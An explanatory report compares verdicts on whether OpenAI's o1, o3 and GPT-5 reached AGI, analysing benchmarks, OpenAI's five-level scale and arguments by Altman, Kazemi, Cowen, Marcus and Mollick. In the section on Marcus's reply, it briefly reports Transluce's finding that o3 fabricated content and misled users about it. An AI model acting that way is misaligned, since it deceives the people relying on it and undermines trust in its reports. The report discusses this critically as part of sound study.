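# Why o1, o3 and GPT-5 received conflicting verdicts on how close they were to human-level AI

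## The models and the verdicts

Between September 2024 and August 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released three generations of reasoning models: o1, o3 and GPT-5. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. o1 did well on exams that OpenAI's previous flagship had mostly failed, and people inside and outside the company began to argue about whether it or its successors had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Some said yes, some said no, and others gave a percentage or a number of minutes.

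### What a reasoning model does

OpenAI's flagship in September 2024 was GPT-4o, which begins its reply as soon as it has the question. o1 first plans an approach and can explore several before it answers, according to Axios's *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) ("Strawberry" was the project's code name). For users, the visible difference was a pause of some seconds while the software worked out of sight, which Metz (2024) described in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*. OpenAI showed users a summary of the chain of thought but hid the raw text.

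The difference comes from training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, receives a reward for the good ones and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. During this training, o1 got better at catching its own mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones, and dropping approaches that were not working. OpenAI has published few details of the process.

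A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, so if it must answer at once, it can do little computation on a problem with many steps. Writing out a chain of thought lets it do more, and later steps can use the intermediate results. The explainer *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search, in which o1 tries different approaches within one running text, without a separate search program. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used in training. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly as test-time compute grew. But it plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount, so steady gains in accuracy required larger and larger increases in compute.

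There is a second way to spend test-time compute, which is to have the model answer the same question many times and then choose among the answers. OpenAI did both on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American high school students:

- GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average.
- o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.
- o1 solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64.
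- o1 solved 93% when a second, trained scoring function picked the best of 1,000 answers.

Voting works because right answers tend to coincide while wrong ones scatter, but its gains level off as samples are added. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) include an older case, the language model Minerva, where a majority vote raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3% but stopped helping before 100 samples. Once there are enough samples to identify the model's most common answer, adding more doesn't change the result. A scoring function can do better than voting because it can pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

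### The releases

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The 74% above was the score of the unfinished o1. The version people could use, o1-preview, scored 44.6% on the same exam with one attempt per problem. The full o1 followed on December 5, 2024. In the accompanying system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model, OpenAI (2024) described the o1 family as a move from fast, intuitive thinking toward slower, more deliberate reasoning.

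Two weeks later, on December 20, OpenAI showed the first version of o3, skipping the name o2. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* that only safety researchers could apply to use it. The o3 that OpenAI released on April 16, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) was a different model. In this report, "o3-preview" means the December model and "released o3" means the April one.

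OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). In ChatGPT, the name covers several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a fast model, gpt-5-main, handles most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, handles harder ones. A router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Another setting, gpt-5-thinking-pro, uses extra test-time compute in parallel. OpenAI presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, so a GPT-5 result can come from the successor to either model, depending on how the tester accessed GPT-5.

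### AGI as a disputed term

OpenAI's charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is demanding in some respects, since a model that answers every exam question but cannot complete a job without supervision would not meet it. But it leaves open which humans the system must outperform and how anyone would count "most" work. Eight years after the charter, OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which kept AGI in the company's mission but did not define it.

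Not all definitions are based on work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them by what they count as an achievement: performance on tasks, replacement of paid labor, a place on a ladder of capabilities, a profile of mental abilities like the one a psychologist would draw up for a person, or efficiency at learning new skills. Because these are different quantities, people who use different definitions may still disagree after seeing more evidence about a model. Aguilera Briones gives an example from before the reasoning models. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, and people argued mostly about whether the model's behavior counted as general intelligence, and much less about what the behavior had been.

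### Ten verdicts

From here on, a "verdict" places a model on a scale or on one side of a line. Several of the verdicts on o1, o3 and GPT-5 are individuals' opinions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, placed o1 on the company's own five-level scale. Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, posted a verdict on o1 a few days after its full release, and Al-Sibai reported it for the news site Futurism. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, responded to o3-preview on the day OpenAI announced it. The economist Tyler Cowen gave his opinion of the released version of o3 in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025).

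The rest come from organizations and research teams that ran tests. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, maintains Chollet's puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a new rule from a few examples. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports on both versions of o3. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, estimates the length of task a model can finish. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists its first figures for o3 and GPT-5 beside later revisions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists give to people.

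| Model | Who judged | Verdict | What was measured | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, then in preview | Sam Altman, in Axios | At the beginning of level two of five | Reasoning ability, with no test named | September 2024 |
| o1 | Vahid Kazemi, in Al-Sibai | AGI | No measurement; a personal opinion | December 2024 |
| o3-preview | ARC Prize | 76%, or 88% with compute limits lifted | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | December 2024 |
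| o3-preview | François Chollet, in Goldman | Not AGI | Whether simple tasks remained that the model could not solve | December 2024 |
| Released o3 | Tyler Cowen, on Marginal Revolution | AGI | An impression from asking many questions | April 2025 |
| Released o3 | ARC Prize | 41% or 53%, depending on reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | April 2025 |
| Released o3 | ARC Prize | Under 3% | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a harder set | April 2025 |
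| Released o3 | METR | 94 minutes | Length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts success half the time | April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 138 minutes | As for released o3 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | Hendrycks and colleagues | 57%, where 100% is AGI | Ten cognitive abilities | October 2025 |

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, whose scores date from 2024 and 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the list in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It warned the same day that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, about seven times its first estimate for GPT-5.

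### The parts of a criterion

Each verdict rests on a criterion, the rule that turns evidence about a model into a level, a label or a number. People often leave much of the rule unstated. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. For the verdicts in the table, it helps to separate the criterion into five parts.

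The verdicts conflict partly because the judges test different things. OpenAI's charter is about paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills and specialized, economically valuable know-how out of their tests, and say their score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore in principle score 100% on their scale and still fall short of the charter's standard. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects its figures to vary widely in other fields.

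Judges also compared the models with different groups of people, and the same answers can look superhuman beside one group and mediocre beside another. Kazemi's comparison was with "most humans". Hendrycks and colleagues use a single well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all such adults. METR times skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and o1 beat them. The company added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, which seems right, because the test was narrow even though the experts set a high standard.

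A verdict also requires a threshold for how well a model must perform. Kazemi's post is unusually open about its threshold. Kazemi concedes that OpenAI had not built something "better than any human at any task", but claims it had achieved AGI by the weaker standard of "better than most humans at most tasks". Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100%. METR doesn't set one. The 50% in its method is a level of reliability, and its result is a duration that readers can interpret for themselves.

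A judge who tests more than one thing needs an aggregation rule to combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues score each of their ten abilities out of 10 percentage points and add up the scores. GPT-5 got the full 10 for mathematics and nothing for storing new long-term memories, and its total was 57%. If they had graded each model by its weakest ability instead, GPT-5 would have scored zero, and so would GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, which got 27% under the actual rule. The results would then have shown no progress between the two models. Cowen's verdict rests on an overall impression, with no explicit aggregation rule.

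The last part is the computing power, attempts, tools and time the model may use. Lifting the compute limits raised o3-preview's score from 76% to 88%. The difference was starker at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, where OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming. Under the contest's rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile of contestants. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

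## OpenAI's placement of o1 at its "reasoners" level

Altman's verdict on o1 relied on a scale that OpenAI had shown its staff at an all-hands meeting on July 9, 2024, two months before o1 came out. Executives said the company was on the first of five levels and close to the second, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. OpenAI regarded the scale as a work in progress and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and its board.

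### Two wordings of level two

The levels became public in two versions. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* includes a short list from an OpenAI document, and Bloomberg's article has a longer description.

| Level | Name | OpenAI's document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The conversational AI of 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
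| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Acts on a user's behalf for several days |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The two wordings of level two set different thresholds. "Human-level problem-solving" doesn't specify which humans or which problems. Bloomberg's version roughly specifies both. Its reference group, people with doctorates, sounds much harder to match, but the problems are only "basic" and the people have to work without tools, which presumably rules out a search engine or a computer.

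It isn't obvious which wording is stricter. People with doctorates get nearly all basic problems right, so a model that matched them would have to be very reliable on easy questions but wouldn't have to solve any hard ones. How strict the shorter wording is depends almost entirely on which humans are meant. In programming contests that OpenAI simulated, GPT-4o placed in the 11th percentile of human competitors, which is poor for a competitor, but most adults can't program at all. If "human-level" means the level of a typical adult, OpenAI had arguably reached level two in programming before o1 existed. But o1 was still far from the level of a specialist working on research problems.

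Axios suspected that AI companies were replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the scale also has no level called AGI. Goldman could not tell whether OpenAI would declare AGI at level four, level five or a later level it had not yet described. Placing o1 at level two therefore doesn't show how far it is from AGI.

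### What Altman claimed

Altman placed o1 on the scale on September 18, 2024, six days after the preview came out, at a T-Mobile event in San Francisco. Axios paraphrased him as saying that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second. McKay's account of the talk, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI*, agrees with this, listing chatbots as the current state of AI and reasoners as "emerging with O1".

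Altman also compared o1 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and predicted improvements like those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. On this comparison, o1 was an early and fairly weak example of a new kind of system.

Two weeks later, at OpenAI's developer day on October 1, the company's product chief asked Altman how close OpenAI was to AGI. Altman replied that people had overloaded the word and that OpenAI was trying to use the levels instead. After listing them "roughly", he said that with o1 "we clearly got to level two". Transcripts differ on what he said next. In the one from Latent Space, a podcast that warned listeners about the poor audio, he describes o1 doing impressive "Python tasks". In a machine transcript of the video commentary *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, the phrase is "cognitive tasks", which would be a much broader claim. Altman cited no test in either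 version.

"Clearly got to" is more confident than "the beginning of", but it still means only that o1 had reached level two. If level two is a threshold, a system that has reached it solves problems as well as people do, but if it is a range of ability, a system at the beginning of it can still be worse than people at many problems. Altman's comparison with GPT-2 only makes sense for a range, whereas both wordings of level two set a fixed human standard and so read more like a threshold. The title of the video commentary reflects the stronger, threshold reading. It puts "We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning" in quotation marks, although Altman's transcribed answer doesn't contain those words.

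Altman also said at the developer day that o1 was not AGI. It "doesn't feel AGI-like in a few important ways", he said, and most of the audience would probably not call even a level-three successor AGI. He considered the ability to speed up scientific discovery, which resembles level four, a very important part of AGI.

### The evidence OpenAI had

OpenAI had published its main evidence for o1's reasoning at the launch on September 12. Unless it stated otherwise, it ran o1 at the highest test-time compute setting. The number of attempts varied from test to test:

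| Test | Attempts allowed | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics exam | One per problem | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME | Most common answer of 64 | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME | Best of 1,000, chosen by a scoring function | No figure | 93% |
| Codeforces programming contests | 10 submissions | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |
| GPQA Diamond science questions | One per question | 73.3% | 77.3% |
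| GPQA Diamond | Most common answer of 64 | 78.3% | 78.0% |

OpenAI announced that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. That claim rests on its 93% score, or about 14 of the 15 problems. With a single attempt, o1 solved about 11. Altman went further on September 23, in an interview reported in Axios' *Sam Altman: AI's next great leaps forward*, saying that the o1 release gave anyone on the internet a tool better at mathematics than all but the top few hundred American students. But the full o1 was not yet available. People could use o1-preview, which solved fewer than 7 of the 15 problems with one attempt, and the smaller o1-mini, for which OpenAI reported about 70%. Altman's description didn't fit o1-preview, though it came closer to fitting o1-mini.

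OpenAI tested o1 in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. The rules were close to the real ones and included the limit of 10 submissions, so o1 had no great advantage in attempts over human competitors. It earned an Elo rating, which ranks players by their results against one another, of 1,673. The version OpenAI entered in the informatics olympiad reached 1,807, better than 93% of competitors.

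GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written so that the answers are hard to find with a web search. It is the only one of the three tests for which OpenAI recruited its own comparison group, the experts with PhDs. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report excerpted by Human Progress. Both o1 and o1-preview beat that with one attempt. Taking the most common of 64 answers hardly changed o1's score, so this result doesn't depend on extra attempts, unlike the AIME ranking.

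o1's ability was uneven across the sciences, however. With one attempt it got 92.8% of the physics questions right, 69.2% of the biology questions and 64.7% of the chemistry questions. OpenAI's results table has no matching breakdown for the experts, so it is possible that o1 beat them overall without beating the chemists at chemistry.

### From exam results to human-level problem solving

Altman never spelled out how results like these would put o1 at level two. The argument would have to run roughly as follows:

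1. A system is at level two if it solves problems at a human level.
2. The AIME, Codeforces and GPQA measure problem solving.
3. o1 does as well on these tests as human experts.
4. So o1 is at level two.

The comparison with experts is strongest for GPQA. On the AIME, o1 is compared with strong high school students, and on Codeforces with people who enter programming contests, about one in nine of whom did better than o1. Neither group is a panel of professional mathematicians or engineers. This may not matter much for an argument about "human-level" ability, because matching either group is well beyond a typical adult.

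Which wording of level two the argument uses matters more. Bloomberg's version is about basic problems, but OpenAI's evidence came from three tests of hard ones. A high score on GPQA shows that o1 could answer many questions that are hard for people with doctorates, but not that it was as dependable as they are on easy ones. The maker of the video commentary also built SimpleBench, a reasoning test on which people outscored the models of the time, and conceded that o1 "still makes plenty of embarrassing mistakes", while adding that people do too.

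The weakest step is from exam questions to problem solving in general. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it and has one correct answer. At work, people often have to figure out what the problem is, find missing information and notice their mistakes without an answer key. Exams are still informative about people, because people who do well on them tend to be good at other things too. The high-IQ society Mensa relies on this when it admits applicants based on their scores on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. According to the commentary, o1's LSAT results would qualify it for Mensa. But the link between exam scores and other abilities was established for humans, and a model trained heavily on problems with checkable answers could do well on exams without having those other abilities.

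Some of the results from the time suggest that o1's gains were indeed narrower than its exam scores:

- When human trainers compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly favored o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model was not suited to every use.
- o1-preview solved 7.7% of the main problems in SciCode, a test in which models write code for scientific research problems. Each of the 80 main problems requires the model to combine solutions to several smaller ones.
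- The startup Cosine had trained the older GPT-4o to work like a software engineer, and its system outscored o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for a model to fix. Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, told Latent Space that even this kind of test was a poor guide to how well the product worked for customers.

SciCode is a very hard test for level two. Some of its problems reproduce methods from Nobel Prize-winning studies, and the commentary reasonably suggests that it belongs closer to level four. A model with a low score is not "human-level" if that means matching a research specialist, but most adults would score no higher.

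Other evidence suggested that o1's abilities extended beyond exams. Cosine had begun training its own system on reasoning written by o1, and Pullen reported that performance was already improving. Andrew White, a chemist at the nonprofit FutureHouse, said in the report excerpted by Human Progress that o1 had ended a year and a half of disappointing progress in chatbots' usefulness for science. A mathematics professor quoted in the commentary got a new proof from the smaller o1-mini after 43 seconds and found it more elegant than the human one. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, according to the commentary.

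In the September 23 interview, Altman retold a more measured opinion from the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao had compared earlier AI to a very incompetent graduate student, and the new model to a mediocre one to whom a mathematician could give tasks. A mediocre graduate student is some way short of doctorate level, though Tao was presumably thinking of research, not basic problems.

The commentary also makes a broader argument for Altman's claim, that by October 2024 it had become easier to invent a reasoning challenge that o1 would pass and an educated adult would fail than one with the opposite result. Unlike a list of exam scores, this argument takes o1's failures into account as well as its successes. But a "reasoning challenge" here is still a short, self-contained question, so the argument has the same gap as the one from exams.

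Altman's modest claim that o1 was at the beginning of level two is reasonable for mathematics, science and programming questions with checkable answers. The claim that o1 had reached human-level problem solving in general goes beyond the evidence. Another test could not settle the matter, because OpenAI has not specified the problems, the comparison group of people or the score that would define level two. As far as its public statements show, it has not published a pass mark for any other level either. Altman's placement is therefore hard to refute, but outsiders can learn little from it beyond what they can learn from the test scores.

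### Whether the levels form a ladder

Even with a pass mark for each level, the numbering might be misleading. Soon after Bloomberg's report, David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, objected that the five levels describe different applications or outcomes, not successive degrees of one ability. To use them as a measure of progress, OpenAI would need to know what each one requires and that they will arrive in order, and Manheim doubted that it knew either.

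Manheim noted that plenty of people act independently for days at a time without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate, so level three doesn't seem to require level two. Likewise, grocery stores, taxi companies and factories often run without any PhDs on staff, so an AI could perhaps do the work of an organization (level five) without being able to invent anything (level four). Manheim thought that a future model could have almost any combination of the levels, and suspected that the scale was mainly a marketing device.

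A second complaint was that the upper levels go far beyond "human-level" AI. A system that does the work of a whole organization would be superintelligent by some definitions. Even a level-two system would have an advantage over a person with a doctorate, since it would work much faster and know many more fields.

Google DeepMind's scale, which Goldman compared with OpenAI's, runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". Each level requires better performance than the one before, so a system can't be an expert without also being competent. OpenAI's scale doesn't guarantee that systems will reach its levels in order, because reasoning, acting and inventing are different activities.

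The best reply to Manheim is that a developer's scale may mark product stages. OpenAI may have expected to build reasoners before agents because it planned to make agents out of reasoners, even if people or another company's systems develop these abilities in a different order. Altman said something similar at the T-Mobile event, where he remarked that the step from level one to level two had taken a while but that level two "enables level three relatively quickly". This is plausible because a system that acts for a long time needs to plan and to catch its own mistakes, and o1's training had improved both. The prediction also did fairly well, as OpenAI released its first agent four months later.

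The reply justifies the order of the levels, but the more the scale describes OpenAI's product plans, the less o1's position on it shows how close o1 was to human ability. If level two is a product stage, then placing o1 there means that OpenAI had begun to sell systems that reason before they answer. That was true, and it would have been true even if o1 had been somewhat worse than people at solving problems.

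### Later claims about level three and beyond

The first agent was Operator, which OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025. It used a web browser for the customer. Altman defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently" (Willison, *Introducing Operator*). In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* advertised a system that handled complex tasks "from start to finish" on its own computer. The suggested tasks included buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast and making a slide deck about three competitors.

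Whether this was level three again depends on how the level is defined. Both products took actions, which is all OpenAI's document required. Bloomberg's version required acting on a user's behalf for several days, and the tasks in the advertisement are much smaller.

In September 2026, OpenAI made a claim closer to the several-day standard. It said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. That definition refers to how long a person would need, whereas Bloomberg's wording refers to how long the system itself keeps working. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That sounds like level four, but OpenAI's description covers only AI research, which is much narrower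 than invention in general.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders had gone back to using the term "AGI", which Altman wanted to use less. In 2024 the company had a commercial reason to be careful with the term, because its agreement with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Claiming to have reached level two did not affect the agreement. Commentators disagreed about how the AGI clause affected OpenAI's incentives. Goldman thought that declaring AGI would work to the company's advantage, while the video commentary saw an incentive to define AGI as something distant. Willison noted that the clause appeared to end in April 2026.

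That same month, Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying of progress toward AGI that they were "basically 70 to 80% there". In September 2026, at a briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this answer as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term.

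## The claims that o1 and o3 are AGI

Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called o1 AGI in December 2024, and Cowen called o3 AGI in April 2025. Kazemi compared o1 with people, while Cowen compared o3 with what he had expected AGI to be like. A model could outperform most people at most things and still fall short for someone who had expected AGI to match Einstein.

### Better than most humans at most tasks

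Kazemi's argument has two premises:

1. A system is AGI if it is better than most humans at most tasks.
2. o1 is better than most humans at most tasks.

The full statement appears in the blog post *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024). Kazemi thought that OpenAI had reached AGI even before o1, and that o1 only made this clearer. Much of the statement was a response to people who think language models can only follow recipes. Kazemi argued that the scientific method is a recipe too (observe, hypothesize, verify), that scientists get their intuition from trial and error, and that examples can teach anything. If that's right, a language model could in principle learn most tasks, but Kazemi gave no evidence that o1 had learned them.

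The comparison with "most humans" sets a low bar for specialized work. Most adults can't read an X-ray, draft a contract or speak Hungarian, so a system can do all of these badly and still outperform them. A model could therefore satisfy Kazemi's definition and still be worse at every job than the person who holds it. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, objected that the definition rewards breadth even when the results are dubious, and that no AI could yet compete with human workers in a serious and general way. Both points are fair, but Kazemi could accept them and still call o1 AGI.

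"Most humans at most tasks" is also ambiguous, even if everyone agrees on the people and the tasks. It could mean that for most tasks, the model beats most people, or that for most people, the model beats them at most tasks. Suppose there are three people and three tasks. A model beats Ann and Ben at the first task, Ben and Carla at the second, and nobody at the third. The first reading is true, since the model beats two of the three people at two of the three tasks. The second is false, since Ben is the only person it beats at more than one task. This can happen because people are good at different things. Percentiles, like those OpenAI published for o1 in programming contests, can only support the first reading, because they give the share of people who did worse on each test without showing whether they were the same people.

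Counting the tasks is even harder. Translating among 20 languages could count as one task, or as 380 if each direction is counted separately. The verdict also depends largely on who chooses the tasks. A list of university subjects would favor o1, but a list of what an ordinary person does in a day, such as cooking, driving and remembering what a colleague wanted last week, would not. Psychologists avoid counting tasks by defining general intelligence statistically, as what a person's scores on different tests have in common. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), people debating AGI have mostly ignored this research. It might not help much, though, because abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in a model.

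*Have We Achieved General AI* calls Kazemi's claim "somewhat reasonable" if one accepts the definition, which at least avoids questions about understanding and awareness. The post still rejects the AGI label, partly because language models depend on human work for everything they produce. That seems a weak reason, since human students also learn from other people's writing. Its complaint about brittleness is better, because if a small change in a question can make a model answer wrongly, a good score on one version of a task may not show that the model is better than people at it.

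### Smarter than expected

Cowen told readers of Marginal Revolution to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" As an argument, this becomes:

1. If a system seems as smart, after many questions, as you expected AGI to be, then it is AGI.
2. o3 seems that smart to people who question it at length.

Cowen dismissed benchmarks and suggested that AGI might be something he knows when he sees it. This view has some merit, because developers can train models to do well on a published test but can't prepare for whatever a particular person decides to ask.

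A reader's questions still test a skewed sample of abilities. They are limited to what the reader can type and a model can answer within minutes, on subjects the reader knows enough about to ask. Outside those subjects, the reader can't easily tell a right answer from a fluent mistake. Asking each question once gives little evidence of reliability, and no conversation shows whether the model could finish a week's work or would remember the conversation a month later.

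Another problem with using expectations as the threshold is that people expect different things, so o3 would be AGI for one reader and not for another. In Cowen's defense, using past expectations can keep people from raising their standard as they get used to talking with computers. Someone who would have called o3 AGI in 2015 might demand more today simply because o3 exists. But this only works if people wrote their expectations down beforehand. Cowen asked readers to recall theirs after seeing o3, when it is easy to misremember.

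The next day, Cowen changed his argument to a comparison with people, much closer to Kazemi's. In a follow-up that New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes, he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He conceded that o3 makes mistakes and that people can trick it, typically with questions that are quite simple for humans, and added that he didn't mind if readers preferred not to call it AGI. By July he had a third argument, that AGI already existed by the original definition, according to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025).

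Cowen didn't expect AGI to transform the economy quickly. In his original post, he predicted that people would take a long time to learn to use it properly and that securities prices wouldn't move much. So the lack of economic upheaval in 2025 doesn't count against his verdict, although it would count against a verdict based on how much paid work AI had taken over.

### Four hard cases

Some unusual cases make it easier to see what the two tests measure:

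| Case | Better than most humans at most tasks? | As smart as expected? |
|---|---|---|
| A calculator | No, unless each sum is a separate task | No |
| An encyclopedia | Only if nearly all the tasks are questions of fact | No, unless the user asks only for facts |
| A brilliant person who forms no new memories | Yes for short tasks, no for many long ones | Probably, in one conversation |
| A model that answers expert questions but fails a child's puzzle | Yes, if such failures are a minority | Depends on whether the user tries the puzzle |

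Both tests exclude the calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but does nothing else. The encyclopedia is harder to exclude because it covers almost every subject. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a look-up table with a suitable reply to anything anyone could type, which is in effect a limitless encyclopedia. Maudlin argued that it would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but that nobody would think it intelligent. If "AGI" means a system that can do what people do, the table would qualify for all tasks done by typing. But passing Kazemi's test or Cowen's would not establish that a system is AGI if the term means a system that thinks.

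Most people would call the person who cannot form new memories intelligent, perhaps more intelligent than themselves. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and did not think that such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Someone with this deficit would still struggle in any job that involves learning from last week's mistakes, so general intelligence does not seem to guarantee the ability to replace a worker.

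The model that fails a child's puzzle resembles o3. Such a failure can't refute a claim about most tasks, so Kazemi and Cowen can both dismiss it. François Chollet, by contrast, denied that o3-preview was AGI because of such failures. A simple failure might also indicate a larger problem if it suggests that the model gave its expert answers from memory without working them out.

### Marcus's reply to Cowen

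Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thought o3's failures were such a symptom. His scathing reply, *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, came a day after Cowen's first post. Marcus wrote that Cowen had ignored the definitions in the literature, including those from the people who coined the term AGI. The classic definition is roughly a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. Marcus also wrote that Cowen had not explained why o3 met his standard when earlier models had not.

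Marcus also cited specific failures:

- Colin Fraser, a skeptic of language models, posted examples of o3's mathematical mistakes within minutes of the release. In a more systematic test of adding integers, Fraser found that o3 was right about 87% of the time.
- Transluce, a company that studies models' chains of reasoning, published many examples of o3 making things up and misleading users about it.

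Marcus's explanation for these failures was that language models do well on prompts close to many examples in their training data but often fail on prompts that differ subtly. He called such systems "pointillistic" because their success depends on the exact details of the question.

Marcus's comparison overstates how much the addition result counts against Cowen's claim. He compared o3's 87% with the perfect scores of ordinary software, but being worse than a calculator at arithmetic does not make a system less than human. The relevant comparison is with people adding the same numbers under the same conditions. Someone with a pencil would presumably do better than 87%, but someone working in their head might not. The fabrications count more against Cowen's claim, because a test based on the impression a model makes will overrate one that makes things up convincingly.

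Marcus's explanation is plausible for many of the failures, but it is hard to test. A researcher commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) pointed out that language has so many dimensions that nearly every new input differs from all the training examples in some way. Without a measure of closeness, one can call any success close to the training data and any failure far from it.

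Marcus is right that Cowen should have engaged with the definitions of AGI. But "anything cognitive that a human can" is also ambiguous, because no single person can do everything that some human can do. A system that had to do all of it would need a wider range of abilities than anyone who has ever lived. Marcus's strongest point is that Cowen didn't compare o3 with earlier models. Cowen named April 16, 2025 as a possible "AGI day", but nothing in his post shows what o3 could do that its predecessors could not.

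### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, discussed Cowen's claim a few days later in his essay *On Jagged AGI*, giving examples for and against it. Given one vague request, o3 took a couple of minutes to produce slogans, a logo, a marketing and financial plan and a mock website for a cheese shop. But according to a summary of the essay, it failed a simple variation on the riddle about a surgeon who is the patient's mother, because it had seen the original in training. Mollick did not think this failure negated o3's successes. In a passage quoted in asator's *Ist ChatGPT o3 schon klüger als wir alle?*, he noted that the model could solve much harder brainteasers.

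Mollick wrote that he really didn't know whether o3 was AGI, given the problems with defining the term. He thought that people could credibly see o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as "jagged AGI". In the passage that Willison (2025) reproduced, he described this as AI that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to find out where it works. For Mollick, AI differs from calculators, which are also superhuman at some things and useless at others, because it can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not specifically trained on.

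Kazemi's and Cowen's tests don't consider how easily a user can tell which tasks a model will fail. Two models could each succeed at 80% of tasks, but if one always fails at the same easily recognized kind of task and the other fails at tasks that look just like the ones it gets right, only the first is easy to rely on. A commenter at Daily Nous made a similar comparison with a philosophy professor, who can usually tell you which of their answers are shaky. Mollick's description covers this difference because it includes the need for an expert who can find the failures.

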